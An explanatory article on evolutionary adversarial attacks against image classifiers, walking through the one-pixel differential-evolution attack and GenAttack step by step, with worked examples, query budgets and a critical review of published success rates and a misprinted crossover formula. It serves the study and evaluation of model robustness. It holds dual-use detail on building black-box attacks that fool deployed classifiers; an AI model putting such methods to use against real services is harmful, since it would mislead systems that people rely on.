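# Genetic algorithms for adversarial images, compared with evolutionary attacks on text

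## Adversarial images and evolutionary search

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that an image classifier gets it wrong but a person still recognizes what it shows. Most methods use calculus. The attacker takes a network whose internals they can inspect, calculates how changing each pixel would damage the prediction, and changes the pixels accordingly. Two research groups arrived at this approach independently in 2013, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Evolutionary attacks use trial and error instead. The attacker keeps a set of altered images, sends each one to the model, and breeds new ones from those that came closest to causing a mistake.

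That procedure requires neither access to the model's internals nor an image as input. Researchers have used it to fool image classifiers by changing one pixel (the one-pixel attack) or by changing every pixel slightly (GenAttack), and to fool text classifiers by swapping words for similar ones. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on chatbots and AI agents based on the same idea.

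### Images, classifiers and errors

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat a grey image of h by w pixels as a vector x with h × w entries, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image needs three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue, so even a small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries. The classifier is a function F that takes this vector and returns one number per class. Its last step, the softmax, makes those numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest number, so an attacker only needs to make some other class score higher than the correct one.

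The usual formal definition of an adversarial example includes a distance limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an altered input x′ as an adversarial example for x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between the two is at most some small number ε. The limit stands in for a human judge, on the assumption that a small enough change doesn't alter the true class. NIST's definition instead refers directly to people, who must still recognise the altered image as belonging to its original class. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can exceed the distance limit, because it changes nearly every number in the array, even though nobody would notice the shift.

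Many researchers also require that the model classify the original image correctly. This matters because, as Carlini and Wagner note, if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attack that may pick the easiest wrong class needs no change on the other 20% of images.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because the model must output one class that the attacker chose beforehand. On a model with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 classes, while a targeted attack needs one in particular. If the model has only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same. Carlini and Wagner point out that anyone with a targeted attack can build an untargeted one by running it once for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original. Some targets are much easier to reach than others, so a targeted result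 means little unless the researcher explains how the targets were chosen, for example at random or by taking the hardest.

Finding an adversarial image can be framed as a search problem in two ways. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) minimises the perturbation x′ − x, subject to the model making an error. The alternative is to fix the permitted distance in advance and look for an error anywhere within it. This second kind of search repeatedly produces candidates that exceed the limit, and the attacker has to move them back inside it, a step called projection. When the limit applies to each value separately, projection means clipping every value that exceeds it.

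### Measuring the change

Research on adversarial images mostly uses three distances. If a grey image of three pixels, x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), is changed to x′ = (0.20, 0.80, 0.50), the perturbation is (0, 0.30, −0.40).

- The L0 distance counts the values that differ. Here it is 2.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation: √(0² + 0.30² + 0.40²) = √0.25 = 0.50.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest single change, whichever direction it goes: 0.40.

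Raising all three pixels of the original by 0.10 instead increases the L0 distance to 3, but reduces the L2 distance to about 0.17 and the L-infinity distance to 0.10. Which of the two altered images is closer to the original therefore depends on the distance measure. An L0 limit lets an attacker change a few pixels by any amount, which can produce a glaring dot, while an L-infinity limit allows changes everywhere as long as each one is small. The L2 distance is a compromise between the two, since it stays small under many tiny changes but grows quickly with a few big ones.

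Differences in how papers count L0 and scale pixel values can mislead readers who compare their distances. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels for L0, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change adds one to the distance, not three. An L-infinity distance of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work suggesting that distances of this family reasonably approximate how different two images look to a person, though they add that no distance is a perfect measure. Carlini and colleagues call limits of this type highly restricted compared with what real attackers can do. They still defend these limits because they are exact, so two laboratories can agree on whether an image is within them, and because a model that fails under such narrow conditions will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

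### What the attacker can see

An attack's method depends on what information the attacker can get from the victim model, the model under attack. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) classifies attacks by the information they use, and this classification remains useful.

An attacker with full (white-box) access has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. A single gradient computation gives the direction and rate at which the output would change if each pixel's value were increased slightly.

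An attacker with score-based access cannot see the model's parameters but can submit an input and read the probability of each class. Submitting an input and receiving an output is called a query. With label-only access, each query returns only the predicted class. Security researchers call both situations black-box access.

Real services often return only some of the class scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a commercial image service of the time that returned scores only for its top few classes. This makes a targeted attack harder, because the class the attacker wants may not be in the list, which leaves the attacker no score to improve.

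Attacks that get less information from each query generally need more queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) gives this as the reason label-only attacks need more than score-based ones. Suppose a change to an image lowers the model's score for the correct class from 0.90 to 0.80. An attacker who sees scores knows the change helped, while one who sees only labels gets the same answer as before.

### The evolutionary loop

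An evolutionary algorithm needs a way to represent candidates and a way to score them. In an attack on images, each candidate is a perturbation or an altered image, and the current set of candidates is the population. The attacker ranks candidates by their fitness, a number computed from the model's output. For an untargeted attack, fitness might be one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

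Dong and colleagues describe the general loop, and a small invented example shows each step. The example reuses the three-pixel image with an L-infinity limit of 0.10 and assumes the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90.

The attacker begins with an initial population, usually random. Let it hold four perturbations and let one query each reveal the probability of the correct class:

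| Candidate | Perturbation | Probability of the correct class | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+0.10, 0, −0.05) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | (0, −0.10, −0.10) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| C | (−0.05, +0.10, 0) | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| D | (−0.10, 0, +0.10) | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The algorithm then selects parents, favouring fitter candidates. Here it picks A and B. Many algorithms make this step partly random, so a weak candidate with one useful feature occasionally passes it on.

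Variation then creates new candidates from the parents. Crossover combines parts of two or more candidates. For example, a child that takes its first value from A and the other two from B is (+0.10, −0.10, −0.10). Mutation makes a random change to a single candidate. It might raise the third value by 0.03, to −0.07. If it lowered the value by 0.03 instead, to −0.13, the child would exceed the limit, and projection would put the value back at −0.10.

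Scoring the child takes a fifth query. Suppose the correct class now gets 0.55 and its nearest rival 0.40. The model still classifies the image correctly, but the child's fitness of 0.45 is higher than any in the table. Survivor selection then determines which images enter the next generation. If the best four of the five survive, the child joins A, B and C, and D is discarded.

This scheme never loses the best candidate, because old and new candidates compete in one pool. Other schemes replace the whole population with children each generation, except for the best candidate, which they carry over unchanged. This practice, called elitism, preserves the best candidate when crossover and mutation produce only worse ones. It requires no extra model queries, because the attacker already has the survivor's score (assuming the model always returns the same output for the same input).

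The loop normally repeats until a candidate makes the model err or the attacker runs out of queries. If each generation produces as many children as the population has members, an attack with a population of 50 uses 50 queries for the first population and 5,000 for the next 100 generations.

The version just described, which uses both crossover and mutation, is a genetic algorithm. Differential evolution builds a new candidate by adding a scaled difference between two members of the population to a third. Its steps therefore shrink automatically as the members get closer together.

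An evolution strategy, in the form common in attacks on images, samples candidates from a normal distribution around a centre and moves the centre towards the samples that scored well, without splicing candidates together. CMA-ES, a well-known variant, also reshapes the distribution to favour directions that worked before. Random search keeps one candidate instead of a population, tries a random change, and accepts the change only if it helps. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) equates this rule with hill-climbing.

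Natural evolution strategies, the method Ilyas and colleagues use, could be classed as either evolutionary search or gradient descent, and the choice is partly a matter of taste. The attacker adds random noise to the current image many times, in opposite pairs, and queries the model with each noisy copy. The attacker then weights each noise pattern by the score its copy received and averages the results. This average approximates the gradient, so the attack can then proceed much like an ordinary white-box attack.

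### Searching with queries alone

Every step of the loop relies on a fitness value, which an attacker with score-based access can compute from a single query. No step requires knowing how the model arrived at its output, so the search can still work when the model contains operations that have no gradient, or when the candidates cannot be changed by small amounts, as with words in a sentence. Dong and colleagues give this as a main reason for using evolutionary search against deployed systems.

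An attacker can also estimate a gradient by nudging each value up and then down and comparing the two scores. This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 queries for a full gradient of the 32-by-32 colour picture, before the attacker has taken one step. Natural evolution strategies reduce the number of queries by sampling random directions. A genetic algorithm uses its queries to test candidate images instead of estimating a gradient, and any candidate might already succeed.

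Gradient-free search still has limited power, because each query returns only a handful of numbers about one point, while a white-box attacker gets a slope for every pixel. Carlini and colleagues therefore expect gradient-free attacks to do worse than gradient-based ones almost always. They treat the opposite result as strong evidence of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless without making the model any harder to fool. The basic evolutionary loop works even less well when the attacker sees only the predicted label, because all candidates have the same fitness until one is misclassified, so selection can't favour any of them.

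### Success, queries and distortion

The most commonly reported measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked images on which it produces an error within its limits. This rate means little on its own, because an attacker can raise it by allowing larger changes to the image or more queries to the model.

An attack's success rate depends partly on how much distortion is allowed. If the distance limit is loose enough, the attacker can replace the picture with a different one. Carlini and colleagues use this to check the experiment itself. Success must rise as the limit loosens, and with enough distortion a model's accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. If it doesn't, the attack probably has a bug.

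The other is queries, which take time and often cost money. Ilyas and colleagues calculated in 2018 that an attack with a million queries on one commercial service would cost about $2,400, because the service charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. That price is out of date, but NIST still ranks reducing the number of queries as the primary challenge for black-box attacks. An attacker can often reduce the distortion by using more queries.

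*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines a successful attack as one that finds an error within a fixed distance and a fixed number of queries. Comparisons are cleanest when the researcher keeps two of the three quantities fixed. Dong and colleagues distinguish a fixed-budget comparison, which measures how well each method does with the same number of queries, from a fixed-target comparison, which measures how many queries each needs to reach the same result. Because evolutionary search is random, they also expect researchers to do several independent runs and report the spread alongside the median.

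Even then, average query counts can mislead. One attack might fool 70 images in 100 with a median of 500 queries, while another fools 95 with a median of 2,000. If both medians cover only the successes, the first attack may look more efficient only because it failed on the hard images. Counting how many images each attack has fooled after 500 queries, and again after 2,000, would show whether it is.

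Success rates are comparable only if the attack conditions also match. Targeted and untargeted success rates measure different tasks, as do rates under an L0 limit and an L-infinity limit. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and can't be compared directly across different threat models. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants.

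## Changing one pixel with differential evolution

The one-pixel attack is an evolutionary attack under the tightest possible L0 limit. The attacker may change only one pixel, to any colour, and has score-based access. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017; journal version 2019), Su, Vargas and Sakurai found that this is often enough to change a classifier's output on small images. An older attack had used single-pixel changes as a first step towards changing about 30 pixels, but Su and colleagues appear to have been the first to measure how often one pixel is enough.

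### How the search works

A pixel has a position and a colour, so each candidate is five numbers: x, y, red, green and blue. A 32 by 32 pixel image has 1,024 positions, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are roughly 17 billion possible candidates, of which the attack tests at most about 40,000.

The first population has 400 candidates. The attack draws their positions uniformly from the whole image and their colours from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. About a third of the colour values fall outside the permitted range of 0 to 255, so an implementation has to clip them.

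In each generation, the attack makes 400 children, one for each place in the population, with the standard formula of differential evolution:

child = a + F × (b − c)

Here a, b and c are three different candidates picked at random, and F is a scale factor, which Su and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose the three are:

- a = (10, 12, 200, 30, 40)
- b = (20, 8, 100, 90, 60)
- c = (14, 16, 40, 50, 20)

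The difference b − c is (6, −8, 60, 40, 40), and half of it is (3, −4, 30, 20, 20). Adding that to a gives the child (13, 8, 230, 50, 60), a slightly brighter pixel three columns and four rows away from a's. Another version of the paper, *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017), has a plus sign between b and c, which must be a misprint because the method depends on differences between candidates.

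Each child competes only with the candidate that has the same number in the population, and the fitter of the two survives. Su and colleagues call this candidate the parent, although it may contribute nothing to the child, because the attack uses no crossover and the formula combines three candidates picked at random. This rule provides elitism without a separate step. It also keeps one strong candidate from taking over the population as quickly as it could if all 800 candidates competed in a single pool, so the search keeps testing different parts of the image for longer.

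The fitness function is a single class probability, with no other terms. Targeted attacks try to raise the probability of the target class, while the untargeted attack on large images tries to lower the probability of the true class. A run lasts up to 100 generations but ends early if the target class's probability rises above 90% or the true class's probability drops below 5%.

The population of 400 may be larger than necessary. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) used 200 candidates on medical images and found that a larger population rarely raised success but slowed the search considerably.

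### Results on small and large images

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters across the image. They ran the experiment on the original test set and on a version from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The Kaggle version contains 300,000 images, some of them rotated, clipped, blurred or speckled with bad pixels.

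| Network | Untargeted, Kaggle copy | Targeted, Kaggle copy | Untargeted, original set | Targeted, original set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 19.8% | 22.6% | 3.4% |
| Network in Network | 71.7% | 23.2% | 35.2% | 4.8% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 16.5% | 31.4% | 5.6% |

The untargeted success rates on the Kaggle copy are at least twice those on the original set, and the counting method doesn't explain the difference. On the Kaggle copy, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks per image, one for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if any of them worked. On the original set, they used this method and also ran a direct untargeted attack, and the two gave nearly the same rates (32.0% and 35.2% for Network in Network, with smaller gaps for the other two networks).

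The choice of images probably explains part of the gap. On the original set, Su and colleagues attacked only images that the network classified correctly. On the Kaggle copy, they attacked every sampled image, including misclassified ones, and apparently treated the network's prediction as the label to change. Under that rule, changing a misclassified image's label to the correct one would count as a success.

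Still, this can't account for most of the difference. The all-convolutional network classified 85.6% of the Kaggle images correctly. Even if the attack had fooled it on every image it got wrong, the attack would still have needed to succeed on about 63% of the others to reach 68.7% overall, compared with 22.6% on the original set. The rest must come from the altered pictures, or from small changes that Su and colleagues made to the networks before retraining them. They suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner images. Higher confidence is the more likely explanation, because they also say they retrained the networks to about the same accuracy as before.

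*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, a 2019 follow-up, kept the same search settings but followed the usual convention of counting only attacks on correctly classified images. By that standard, the success rates to quote are 22.6 to 35.2%. Reviews have nevertheless repeated the higher figures. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* quotes 70.97% from an early version of the original paper. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, still give "up to 68%" for CIFAR-10, which matches the Kaggle results.

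On the Kaggle copy, changing one pixel could move an image into about two other classes on average, but this depended heavily on the classes involved. Cat images were easily misclassified as dogs but hardly ever as automobiles. One dog image could be moved into all nine wrong classes, each with a different one-pixel change.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger pictures, which Su and colleagues resized to 227 by 227 pixels. Their attack fooled AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on 16.04% of 105 images, or about 17. With so few images, the 95% margin of error is roughly seven percentage points in either direction. When the attack succeeded, the wrong class had an average probability of only 22.9%. Su and colleagues attribute this to their fitness function, which lowers the probability of the true class without favoring any particular wrong class.

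"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" describes its attack as competitive with methods that change many more pixels. This is generous, because in the paper's own comparison on Network in Network, a local search that changed 33 pixels fooled 97.9% of images, while changing one pixel fooled 35.2%.

### Testing whether evolution helps

Su and colleagues also compared differential evolution with guessing, in which the attacker picks a random pixel, gives it a random colour and checks the label. They call this random search, but unlike the hill-climbing method of that name, it makes each guess independently of earlier ones. On the Kaggle copy, guessing fooled the all-convolutional network on 49.7% of images, Network in Network on 41.7% and VGG16 on 15.6%. The success rates for differential evolution were 19, 30 and 48 percentage points higher, respectively.

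The paper gives two incompatible figures for the number of random guesses, so it is unclear how much of that advantage is real. It describes the random search as 100 tries per image, then says that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If the random search had only 100 tries, differential evolution may have done better simply because it made hundreds of times as many queries.

The smaller number, 100 tries, fits the results better. With 80,000 guesses, each of the 1,024 pixels would receive about 78 random colours. If 5% of the colours at a single pixel fooled the network, 78 guesses would miss them all only about one time in 50. Random guessing should then have succeeded almost as often as evolution, unless most of the vulnerable pixels worked only within a very narrow range of colours. If 100 is right, we can learn little about evolution from the comparison, but it does show how easily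 the networks were fooled, since trying 100 random one-pixel changes would have been enough to change the all-convolutional network's answer on half the images.

Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) point out in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* that an attacker can also test every pixel of a small image exhaustively if the colours are restricted. If red, green and blue can each take only their lowest or highest value, there are eight colours, and testing all of them at every position of a 32-by-32 image takes 8,192 queries. Differential evolution used an average of 12,400 to 20,000 queries on the three CIFAR-10 networks. The exhaustive method would miss pixels that work only with an in-between colour, so it might fool fewer images, but it is an obvious baseline that the original paper doesn't include. On a 224-by-224 image,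 it would take 401,408 queries, so a guided search is much more useful there.

Roith and colleagues provide a better test on images of that size. They attacked 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, allowing every method up to 10,000 queries per image on InceptionV3 and VGG-16 and up to 40,000 on AlexNet.

| Search method | InceptionV3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
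| Consensus-based optimization | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| One-candidate search | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Natural evolution strategies | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |

The AlexNet result is very close to the original 16.04% and comes from nearly ten times as many images. Differential evolution also succeeded on 1.7 to 2.6 times as many images as the one-candidate search, a hill-climbing form of random search.

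When the one-candidate search succeeded, it took a median of 18 to 28 queries, compared with 386 to 785 for differential evolution. It seems either to find a vulnerable pixel almost immediately or to get stuck. That makes sense if finding a promising pixel doesn't help much in locating the next one, and Roith and colleagues find only weak structure in the one-pixel search problem. Restarting the search from a new random dot whenever it stalls might close some of the gap in success rate, but they don't report testing this.

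These results support keeping a population, but they don't favour differential evolution in particular. Consensus-based optimization, which moves its candidates towards a weighted average that favours the best ones, does just as well. Natural evolution strategies, which use their queries to estimate a gradient, do worst here. Morshed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their review of 32 studies. Differential evolution is the most common method in those studies, but they treat this as evidence only of its popularity, because the studies use different data, networks and measures.

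### The size of the change

An L0 limit restricts how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, so the altered pixel can stand out. Su and colleagues' successful attacks changed each colour channel of the pixel by an average of 123 to 145 levels, out of a possible 255, on the three CIFAR-10 networks, and by an average of 158 on AlexNet.

The size of the change also weakens one of Su and colleagues' theoretical conclusions. A well-known explanation of adversarial examples is that many tiny changes, spread over thousands of values, add up to a large effect on the output. Su and colleagues suggest that this explanation may be unnecessary, since changing a single pixel can fool a network. But a change of 130 levels is large, and a network could be sensitive both to one large change and to the sum of many small ones.

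Allowing more pixels makes the attack much stronger. Changing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate against the all-convolutional network on the Kaggle copy from 68.7% to 86.5%.

It also gives the attacker room to make each change smaller. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, changed five pixels and added a visibility term to the fitness, which the search now tries to minimize:

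fitness = 0.25 × (probability of the true class) + 0.75 × (colour change)

The colour change is the sum of the red, green and blue changes divided by 256, averaged over the altered pixels. Suppose one candidate cuts the true class's probability to 0.40 with a colour change of 0.25, while another leaves the probability at 0.90 with a colour change of 0.05. Their fitness values are about 0.29 and 0.26, so the second wins with the lower value, even though the network is still almost certain of the correct answer. Su and colleagues chose these weights because a low probability was much easier to find than an inconspicuous change, and weighting the probability more heavily made the colour changes grow drastically.

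With F reduced to 0.1, this attack fooled the all-convolutional network on 71.9% of images, Network in Network on 77.6% and VGG16 on 56.5%. The average change per channel was 20, 15 and 23 levels, respectively, a small fraction of what the one-pixel attack needed. Achieving this took many queries, with runs typically using their full allowance of 40,000.

The paper's abstract makes the results look slightly better than they are, because it combines the success rates from F = 0.5 with the smaller colour changes from F = 0.1. The journal version, *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution* (2019), also lowers a headline rate from 78.24% to 72.30%.

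Su and colleagues also used the five-pixel attack to test parts of the algorithm. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.9 increased success only from 70.6% to 72.0%, but made the average colour change about a quarter larger. They also tried crossover, in which a child could take its positions or its colours from the candidate it would compete with. This made no clear difference, with success between 70.9% and 72.3% in every combination. They say this is because a pixel's position and colour only work together, so a colour that fools the network in one place is of little use in another. This seems plausible, though with 500 images per network, gaps of about one percentage point could easily be chance.

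With a weighted sum like theirs, the attacker must decide in advance how much visibility matters. Dong and colleagues describe multi-objective evolution, which instead keeps a range of candidates with different trade-offs between success and stealth. The attacker can choose among them at the end.

Dong and colleagues also point to evolutionary searches that look for diverse adversarial examples to uncover a network's vulnerable regions. An ordinary one-pixel attack stops at the first pixel that works, which is enough for an attacker. Someone testing a network wants to know whether the weakness is confined to one part of the image or spread across it. A search can find this out by favouring successful pixels far from those already found.

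Most later few-pixel attacks do not evolve pixels one by one. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists successors that use reinforcement learning to find vulnerable patches, or Bayesian search to choose which pixels to replace. Pixle rearranges pixels already in the image, and SparseEvo uses evolution again, for attackers who see only the predicted label. *STROKE* (2026), which covers parts of the image with thin rectangles, credits Sparse-RS, a random search, with showing how effective carefully designed sampling can be in this kind of black-box attack.

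### Newer networks

One-pixel attacks still work on some convolutional networks newer than AlexNet, but less often. In Roith and colleagues' experiments, the success rate was 15.4% on AlexNet, 11.1% on VGG-16 and 7.1% on InceptionV3. AlexNet's larger query limit probably explains some of the difference, though half of the successful attacks on it needed fewer than 800 queries. All three networks date from 2015 or earlier.

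Morshed and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2026 and found virtually no standardized measurements of one-pixel attacks on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another, or on the image encoders inside models that handle both pictures and text. They warn against taking this gap as a sign that these newer models are either safer or weaker. Most of the studies they reviewed used a narrow range of data, often CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only four used highly varied images.

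Researchers have continued to improve the attack on convolutional networks. Morshed and colleagues mention one variant that runs up to 57 times faster and another that roughly halves the number of queries on networks such as ResNet-50. They also report that a single-pixel attack cut the accuracy of a medical version of ResNet-50 from 88% to 69%.

It is still unknown how often changing a single pixel would fool ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. The closest evidence on transformers comes from attacks that may change many pixels. *GreedyPixel* (2025) works through an image pixel by pixel and tests eight colour changes at each, raising or lowering red, green and blue in every combination. With no limit on the size of the changes, it fooled ViT-Base on 100% of the ImageNet pictures tested, using an average of 1,620 queries. Another attack, BruSLe, reached 98.6% with 1,509. On VGG19, a convolutional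 network, the two attacks succeeded about as often with only 477 and 391 queries. The transformer therefore took three to four times as many queries to fool, but it was hardly any safer against an attacker who could make that many.

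## Changing every pixel slightly with a genetic algorithm

Each candidate in an attack under an L-infinity limit needs one number for every colour value in the picture, compared with five numbers in a one-pixel attack. That comes to 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 picture and 268,203 for the 299-by-299 pictures that the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 takes.

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) searches this space with a genetic algorithm that holds only six candidates at a time. The attack is targeted and needs score-based access. On colour images, it can change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels. The same group also built a genetic attack on text that year.

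### One generation, step by step

Each candidate is a pattern of noise that the attack adds to the original image. In the first generation, each value in the pattern has a small probability, ρ, of receiving noise, and otherwise stays at zero. The noise comes from a uniform distribution between −αδ and +αδ, where δ is the L-infinity limit and α sets the step size as a fraction of that limit. On CIFAR-10, ρ was 0.05 and α was 1, so a starting candidate changed about 154 of the 3,072 values, each by up to the full limit.

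This invented example of the next step uses the three-pixel image (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) again, with a limit of 0.05 and a population of two, partway through a run.

| Candidate | Noise | Probability of the target class | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+0.04, −0.01, −0.05) | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| B | (−0.02, +0.03, +0.05) | 0.02 | −3.89 |

The fitness is the logarithm of the odds on the target class:

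fitness = ln(probability of the target class) − ln(total probability of all other classes)

For A, this is ln 0.10 − ln 0.90, or −2.20. Alzantot and colleagues use this formula in their released code, *GenAttack* (UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory, 2018). One version of their paper puts only the strongest rival class in the second term. The two formulas give nearly the same number when a single rival holds almost all the remaining probability.

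Since the probabilities add up to 1, the log odds rank candidates in the same order as the target probability, but they space small probabilities further apart. At the start of a targeted attack, the target class may have a probability of 0.00001. A candidate that raises it to 0.0001 has made real progress, but the probability has grown by only 0.00009. The same change adds 2.30 to the log odds, more than the gap between A and B.

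The spacing matters because GenAttack chooses parents according to how far apart the fitness values are. First, though, it copies the best candidate, A, unchanged into the next generation. It then fills the remaining places with children, and draws the parents of each child at random with these probabilities:

probability of choosing a candidate = e^(fitness / T) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over the whole population)

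This is the softmax again, with one extra setting, the temperature T. A high temperature makes the choice nearly even, while a low one exaggerates small differences. The code's default is 0.1. Because fitness is the logarithm of the odds, dividing it by 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power. A's odds on the target class (1 to 9) are 5.4 times B's (1 to 49), and 5.4 to the tenth power is about 23 million, so B would become a parent about once in 23 million draws.

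GenAttack draws each child's two parents separately, so it can pick the same candidate twice, and here it almost certainly picks A both times. Crossover takes each noise value from one parent or the other, so if both parents are A, the child is a copy of A.

Mutation then adds fresh noise from the same uniform distribution to each value with probability ρ. Suppose the first value gains 0.03, raising it from 0.04 to 0.07. That exceeds the limit, so projection cuts it back to 0.05. The child's noise is now (+0.05, −0.01, −0.05), and the altered image is (0.25, 0.49, 0.85).

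The code handles the limit slightly differently from this description. It clips only the image sent to the classifier and leaves the stored noise at 0.07. A later mutation would have to lower that value by more than 0.02 to change the image.

The next generation consists of A and the child, and only the child needs a new query. If the classifier assigns the target class a probability of 0.13 for the child, the child's fitness is −1.90 and it becomes the new best candidate. The attack ends when the classifier ranks the target class first, which can happen at a probability well below 0.5 if the model has many classes.

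With six candidates, each generation after the first adds five new images, so a run of g generations uses 5g + 1 queries. The code reports this number, but it also runs the best candidate through the classifier again in each later generation without counting the repeat.

### The crossover formula in the paper

The paper gives a different rule for crossover from the one in the code. It sets the probability of taking a value from the first parent at

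fitness of parent 1 ÷ (fitness of parent 1 + fitness of parent 2)

This formula works if fitness values are positive, but those of A and B are negative. With A and B as the parents, it gives −2.20 ÷ (−2.20 − 3.89), or 0.36, so the child would take only about 36% of its values from A, the better parent.

The same problem would arise with other numbers. Until the attack succeeds, some other class has a higher probability than the target, so the target's probability is smaller than that of all the other classes combined, and the logarithm of its odds is negative. The logarithm is also negative if the second term contains only the strongest rival. Every crossover in the search would therefore favour the worse parent, and more strongly the further apart the two parents were in fitness.

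The code doesn't have this problem, because it puts the softmax probabilities into the formula instead of the raw fitness values. The probabilities are always positive, and the better parent's is always larger. Huawei (2019) also used the softmax probabilities in its own version of the attack, written for its MindArmour security library. The printed formula is probably a mistake in the write-up, not in the method. However, the public code may not be exactly what produced the published results. The repository dates from May 2018 and last changed in March 2023, according to ecosyste.ms' *GenAttack* page.

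Implementing GenAttack from the paper alone would produce a noticeably different algorithm, as the table below shows. In each row, the better parent has a target probability of 0.10.

| Target probability of the worse parent | Share of values from the better parent, printed formula | Share from the better parent, code at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 36% | more than 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 43% | 99.9% |
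| 0.08 | 47% | 92% |
| 0.09 | 49% | 76% |
| 0.099 | 50% | 53% |

### How much crossover does

The right-hand column also shows that crossover has little effect in much of the search. When one candidate is clearly ahead, it is almost always chosen as both parents, and any weaker candidate drawn contributes hardly any values. All five children are then mutated copies of the leader. The attack keeps the best of the leader and its five children and repeats, which is close to random search with five tries per round.

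Crossover starts to mix candidates only when their target probabilities are within roughly 10 or 20% of one another. They may often be this close, because they descend from the same few parents and differ only by recent mutations. Neither the paper nor the code's instructions report how close the fitness values usually are.

Even between well-matched parents, crossover helps only modestly. If the effects of small changes to an image roughly add up, a child that takes half its values from each parent will on average score midway between them. Crossover helps because the children vary, and selection keeps those that score above that midpoint by chance.

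Alzantot and colleagues suggest that following several candidates at once makes the search less likely to get stuck at a poor solution. This is reasonable for populations in general, but at a temperature of 0.1, GenAttack almost immediately drops any candidate that falls behind, so it rarely pursues different solutions for long. The paper's tests of individual settings cover population size and mutation rate. A run without crossover, or at a higher temperature, would have shown whether maintaining and combining several candidates improves the attack.

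Huawei's version selects much less strictly because its fitness is the target's probability minus the total for all the other classes, without logarithms. At its default temperature of 0.3, it would choose A over B about 63% of the time. If two candidates have target probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001, it chooses between them almost at random, whereas log odds at the same temperature would favour the better one by about 2,000 to 1. Huawei's starting noise can also only brighten pixels. A researcher who tests "GenAttack" with this library is therefore testing a rather different attack from the original.

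### Why the population is so small

Alzantot and colleagues acknowledge that genetic algorithms usually need more candidates as the number of values to search increases, but they use fewer than ten because every new candidate requires a query. A population of 51 uses 50 queries per generation, ten times as many as a population of six, so it uses fewer queries overall only if it finishes in less than a tenth of the generations.

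They tested this trade-off on 20 images, recording the average number of generations and queries until success for several population sizes. Larger populations took fewer generations but used more queries in each. A population of six seemed a reasonable compromise. Twenty images are hardly enough to show that six is better than, say, five or eight, and Alzantot's instructions for running the code use a population of four on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

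The one-pixel attack uses 400 candidates per generation to choose five numbers, while GenAttack uses six to choose thousands, probably because random changes affect the score differently in the two attacks. Finding a good pixel gives little information about where a better one is, so the one-pixel search has to try many places at once. When an attack changes hundreds of values together, almost every candidate raises or lowers the score slightly. The attack can accumulate the small gains, so many small generations work better than a few large ones.

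The low temperature makes a large population even less useful, because most of its members would never become parents and would only serve as extra attempts to mutate the fittest one.

### Making it work on ImageNet

The basic algorithm already succeeded on ImageNet, but it needed a median of 97,493 queries. Two changes brought this down to 11,081.

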